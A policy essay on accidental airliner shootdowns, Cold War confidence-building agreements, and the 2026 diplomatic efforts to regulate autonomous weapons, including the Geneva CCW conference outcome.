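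The Pentagon first announced that the *Vincennes* had shot down an F-14. Later that day Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior officer, acknowledged that it was an airliner, but said it had been outside the commercial air corridor and descending. President Reagan expressed regret and called the shootdown a proper defensive action. In August the military published its inquiry, which found that the plane had been climbing inside the corridor. The investigators thought that stress had led the crew to see what they expected to see. Crowe did not publicly acknowledge until four years later that the ship had been in Iranian waters.

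Most Americans who answered polls at the time thought the ship's action justified. The navy punished nobody, and in 1990 it gave the captain a medal for his period in command. Reagan offered compensation within about a week, but Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and the families had to wait for a settlement in 1996, which provided $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others.

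The lasting changes were practical. Warships in the Gulf paid more attention to civilian radio frequencies and flight schedules. The navy began a research programme on decisions under stress, which influenced its training and display design. It kept the combat system and has since installed it on dozens more ships.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

The Iranian unit that shot down a Ukrainian airliner on 8 January 2020 was expecting an American attack, because Iran had fired missiles at American forces a few hours earlier. Iran had still left its airspace open to civilian flights. According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew had moved their missile battery without realigning it, so its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees. This made the airliner, which was climbing away from Tehran's airport, seem to be approaching from another direction. The crew could not reach their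 command centre, and the operator fired without the approval he needed.

Iranian officials blamed a technical fault in the plane, and the head of the aviation authority said a missile strike was scientifically impossible. But people had filmed the missile, and on 9 January Canada's prime minister said his intelligence services believed Iran had shot the plane down. Iran's armed forces admitted shooting it down on 11 January and blamed human error.

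By then many Iranians were angrier about the lie than about the mistake, and security forces used tear gas on the protesters. Iran later offered $150,000 for each victim, but many families refused because they wanted a full investigation first. In 2023 a military court sentenced ten members of the armed forces to prison, giving the battery's commander the longest term. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice the same year. Canada also started an international campaign to keep airliners away from conflict zones, which contributed to new guidance for governments on when to close their airspace.

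### What the two cases have in common

Both governments began with a false account that cleared their own forces. The United States admitted within hours that it had hit an airliner, perhaps because this was hard to hide, but it was slower than Iran to correct other important details. Outside evidence forced Iran to admit that it, too, had hit an airliner. There might be less evidence of this kind after an automated attack, particularly if the attack happened at sea or the weapon kept no records.

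The domestic reactions were very different, probably because of who had died. Nearly all the passengers on Flight 655 were foreigners to Americans, and most were citizens of a hostile country. Most of those on Flight 752 were Iranians or had Iranian roots, so families in Iran were mourning people their own country's forces had killed. A government seems more likely to face pressure over an accident that kills its own citizens.

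Both governments kept the kind of missile that had killed the passengers, and changed training, punished individuals or supported better warnings for airlines. These changes did not stop such accidents. In December 2024 Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijani airliner over Chechnya while Ukrainian drones were attacking the area, and 38 people died when it crashed in Kazakhstan. President Putin apologised within days that the incident had happened in Russian airspace, but did not acknowledge the role of Russian missiles until October 2025.

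### Agreements after near-disasters

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and translate a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. By the end, Khrushchev was broadcasting his replies on the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Moscow and Washington, which opened that August. The link, often called the red telephone, was a pair of teleprinters, chosen because written messages were less likely to cause misunderstandings. Schelling and others had suggested such a link before the crisis, so the kind of ready proposal Kingdon describes already existed.

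The hotline soon proved useful in an accident involving a third country. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. American carriers launched aircraft to help. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was attacking Egypt.

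American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other in the 1960s. In May 1967, Soviet destroyers scraped the USS *Walker* twice in two days. A year later, a Soviet bomber flew low past an American carrier and then crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew. The United States proposed talks in 1968, but the two countries did not sign the Incidents at Sea Agreement until May 1972.

The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement requires ships to keep clear of each other and forbids crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It also sets out signals for announcing manoeuvres and requires each side to warn the other of dangerous exercises. Naval officers from the two countries met every year to review incidents, mostly out of public view.

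CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) judges that the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions, though Soviet ships were still deliberately pushing against American ones in the 1980s. It succeeded partly because neither navy had to give up a ship and sailors on both sides risked drowning in the same collisions. The hotline between Washington and Moscow required even smaller concessions. Governments would have to concede much more in a treaty that took away a weapon.

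### Proposals for autonomous weapons

Agreements of this kind are confidence-building measures, practices that lower the chance of misreading the other side. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement, in *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces and give governments a way to discuss incidents. A captain following the old rules could use his judgement when something unexpected happened, but engineers would have to write an autonomous vessel's rules into its software beforehand, including rules for meeting a vessel that does not follow them.

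CNAS takes a similar approach to uncrewed ships and aircraft in the western Pacific. It recommends that the United States and its allies first declare their own rules, then make small changes to existing American and Chinese safety agreements, and only later try to negotiate a fuller one. The fuller agreement would provide radio frequencies for uncrewed vehicles to communicate with crewed ones, and would bar both sides from blinding each other's navigation sensors or putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. CNAS also recommends a signal to show that an operator has lost control of a vehicle. If a drone strayed, that signal would be more believable than an explanation the next day, though an attacker could fake it.

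The main difficulty is verification. The table is based on CNAS's list of what another government could and could not readily check.

| Possible to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|
| A vehicle's position and speed | Whether it is autonomous or under remote control |
| Its lights, markings and radio broadcasts | How its software will respond to an attack or a close approach |
| Whether it follows agreed rules from day to day | Which government controls it |
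| For some vehicles, whether they carry weapons | How many vehicles are in an area |

In a flash war, the way software responds to an attack would decide whether an exchange of fire grows or dies out, and outsiders cannot check how it will respond. An agreement could keep two drone fleets apart, which would make a first shot less likely, but it would do little to limit what followed. Rivals also could not see whether the automatic pauses proposed for military AI were switched on.

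Governments also have reasons to keep their rules secret. A navy that announces how close a boat may come before its drones open fire also tells opponents how close they can safely come. CNAS notes that an opponent might provoke an uncrewed vehicle to see how it is programmed to respond. But if the rule is secret, a captain who does not know the limit may cross it by accident. Publishing the rule makes most sense when preventing a clash matters more to a government than winning one.

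An agreement also works only if both sides use it. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. China said it was a civilian craft blown off course by the wind, which is much like claiming a malfunction. The American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day, and China declined. CNAS thinks China treats military contacts as a reward for good behaviour, whereas the United States wants them most when relations are worst. Chinese officials tend to think that trust must come before inspections, and that inspections favour the stronger country.

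Such measures do not stop a government that wants a confrontation. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their border, but their soldiers fought there in 2020. Even so, the agreements may have saved lives, because the soldiers used fists and clubs instead of guns. An agreement can also do harm if one side uses a minor violation as an excuse to escalate. CNAS's proposal would let either country suspend everything except the nuclear rule at any time. That makes the agreement easier to sign, but it would mostly protect people when the danger is lower.

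### The summit in Spain

Governments had two chances in 2026 to agree on broader rules. In February, 85 countries took part in the third summit on the responsible use of military AI, held in Spain. Only 35 signed its declaration, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not, as Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. More than 60 countries, including the United States, had signed the declaration at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024.

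The declaration was not legally binding. It drew on an expert commission's recommendations that people remain responsible for military AI from design to use, and that AI never be able to authorise a nuclear strike. Hiebert quotes Horowitz's warning that negotiations risk becoming disconnected from what armies are doing.

### Geneva in November 2026

The second chance was a conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, four months after the drone strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. It concerned the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which countries restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They have not agreed to restrict a weapon in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva*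 (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

Consensus is difficult even among governments that mostly agree. If each of 128 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸). Governments do influence each other, and small ones rarely hold out alone, but in this case at least two powerful members had made their objections clear beforehand.

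An expert group had been working on a draft since 2024. Support for negotiating from that draft grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). At the group's last meeting, in September 2026, the United States and Russia had several safeguards removed. One would have required people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relies on the Washington Post. 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), written for China's state news agency Xinhua and based on the same Post report, adds that a requirement for weapons to work predictably and reliably was removed. The United States and Russia each sent about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

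The legal news site Jurist reports that Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons, and that any discussion should balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests. Russia also held up the conference on the first day with a procedural dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A Russian diplomat quoted by Hiebert was more direct in 2023, saying that many delegations' priority was human control and that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

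The United States also relied on existing law and wanted voluntary guidelines. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a senior diplomat said the US position had hardened over the six months to September. India and Turkey took a similar view. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) adds that Washington largely prefers to let each country impose its own controls. The United States did not sign the voluntary declaration in Spain, which weakens its case for voluntary rules, though it may have objected to the declaration's content rather than to its being voluntary.

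Most of the other governments thought the laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding treaty. Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries at the conference that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The group also counts 130 supporters worldwide (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Both figures are the campaign's own, but diplomats and journalists also describe a clear majority.

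The argument about existing law has some force, because commanders already have a duty to take precautions, and a drone aimed at a petrol station full of civilians raises legal questions whatever software it carries. But those laws mostly concern how a commander treats people and objects in an attack, and do not require him to know how his software will react to an enemy's. The deleted requirement for predictable weapons would have come closer to doing so, although two predictable programs can still produce a result that neither owner expected.

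*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the conference's last night in detail. Løvold writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the wording agrees with the other reports. Earlier in the week, most countries had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two on Saturday morning, they were discussing a much weaker text, which proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, the conference had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

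The expert group now has until 2028 to do this. Only afterwards will governments decide whether the result should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called it a "significant step forward", given the consensus rule. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the founder of Løvold's organisation, who said it was "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Both descriptions are fair, because the conference extended the talks but did not start treaty negotiations.

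The deaths in Zaporizhzhia seem to have made little difference to the outcome. Support for a treaty had grown during the year, but the New York Times published its investigation only 11 days before the count of more than 70 countries, so most of that growth probably had other causes. The strike was a weak focusing event by Birkland's standards, because the public learned about the drone's autonomy seven weeks later and three deaths attracted limited attention in a war that had killed thousands of civilians. The country that had launched the drone could also veto any new rule.

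### Whether a worse accident would bring rules

Some people expect governments to act only after something much worse. The histories of the hotline and the American law on oil spills support this view. Proposals already exist, and Hiebert argues that middle powers should keep working on a code of conduct so that it is ready when the military powers see its value. If a software fault killed hundreds of people in one night, politicians who had ignored the draft might then want it.

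Others think such an accident would make governments arm faster. The survey by DiGiuseppe and colleagues, on how Americans react to other countries' autonomous weapons, offers some evidence for this. Fear of an enemy can also lead governments to abandon existing rules. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines because they feel threatened by Russia. CNAS expects that in a large war between the United States and China, both would abandon any limits they had placed on their own autonomous weapons.

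An accident in 1954 had both effects. An American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, and radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of its 23 crew died that September. The boat had been outside the danger zone, though the head of the American atomic energy agency suggested it had been inside. The United States later paid Japan $2 million without accepting liability. The incident helped start a worldwide campaign against nuclear tests, and in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the air, underwater and in space. The treaty protected fishermen from fallout but didn't slow the arms race much. The three countries went on testing underground, and the superpowers built thousands more warheads.

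A deadly clash between autonomous weapons could end in a similar way. Governments might buy more of the weapons but agree to keep them away from airports or shipping lanes, or to warn each other when they lose control of one. Such rules would still save lives. A ban on weapons that choose human targets would be much harder, because armies that face jamming see autonomy as a way to keep fighting.

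Governments' responses would also depend heavily on whose weapon it was and whom it killed. If American and Chinese drones fought each other in the South China Sea while both governments were trying to stop them, the governments would share a reason to prevent another clash, as the American and Soviet navies did in 1972. If one country's drone destroyed a school in another, the attacked country would be more likely to want air defences and drones of its own.

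Governments sometimes agree on rules before a disaster happens. In 1995 the members of the same convention banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely. Those weapons were easy to define and few armies depended on them, whereas Russia and Ukraine already build drones by the million and can make many of them autonomous with new software. If a serious accident happened in 2027, the experts in Geneva would already have a draft, but Russia and the United States could still block it.
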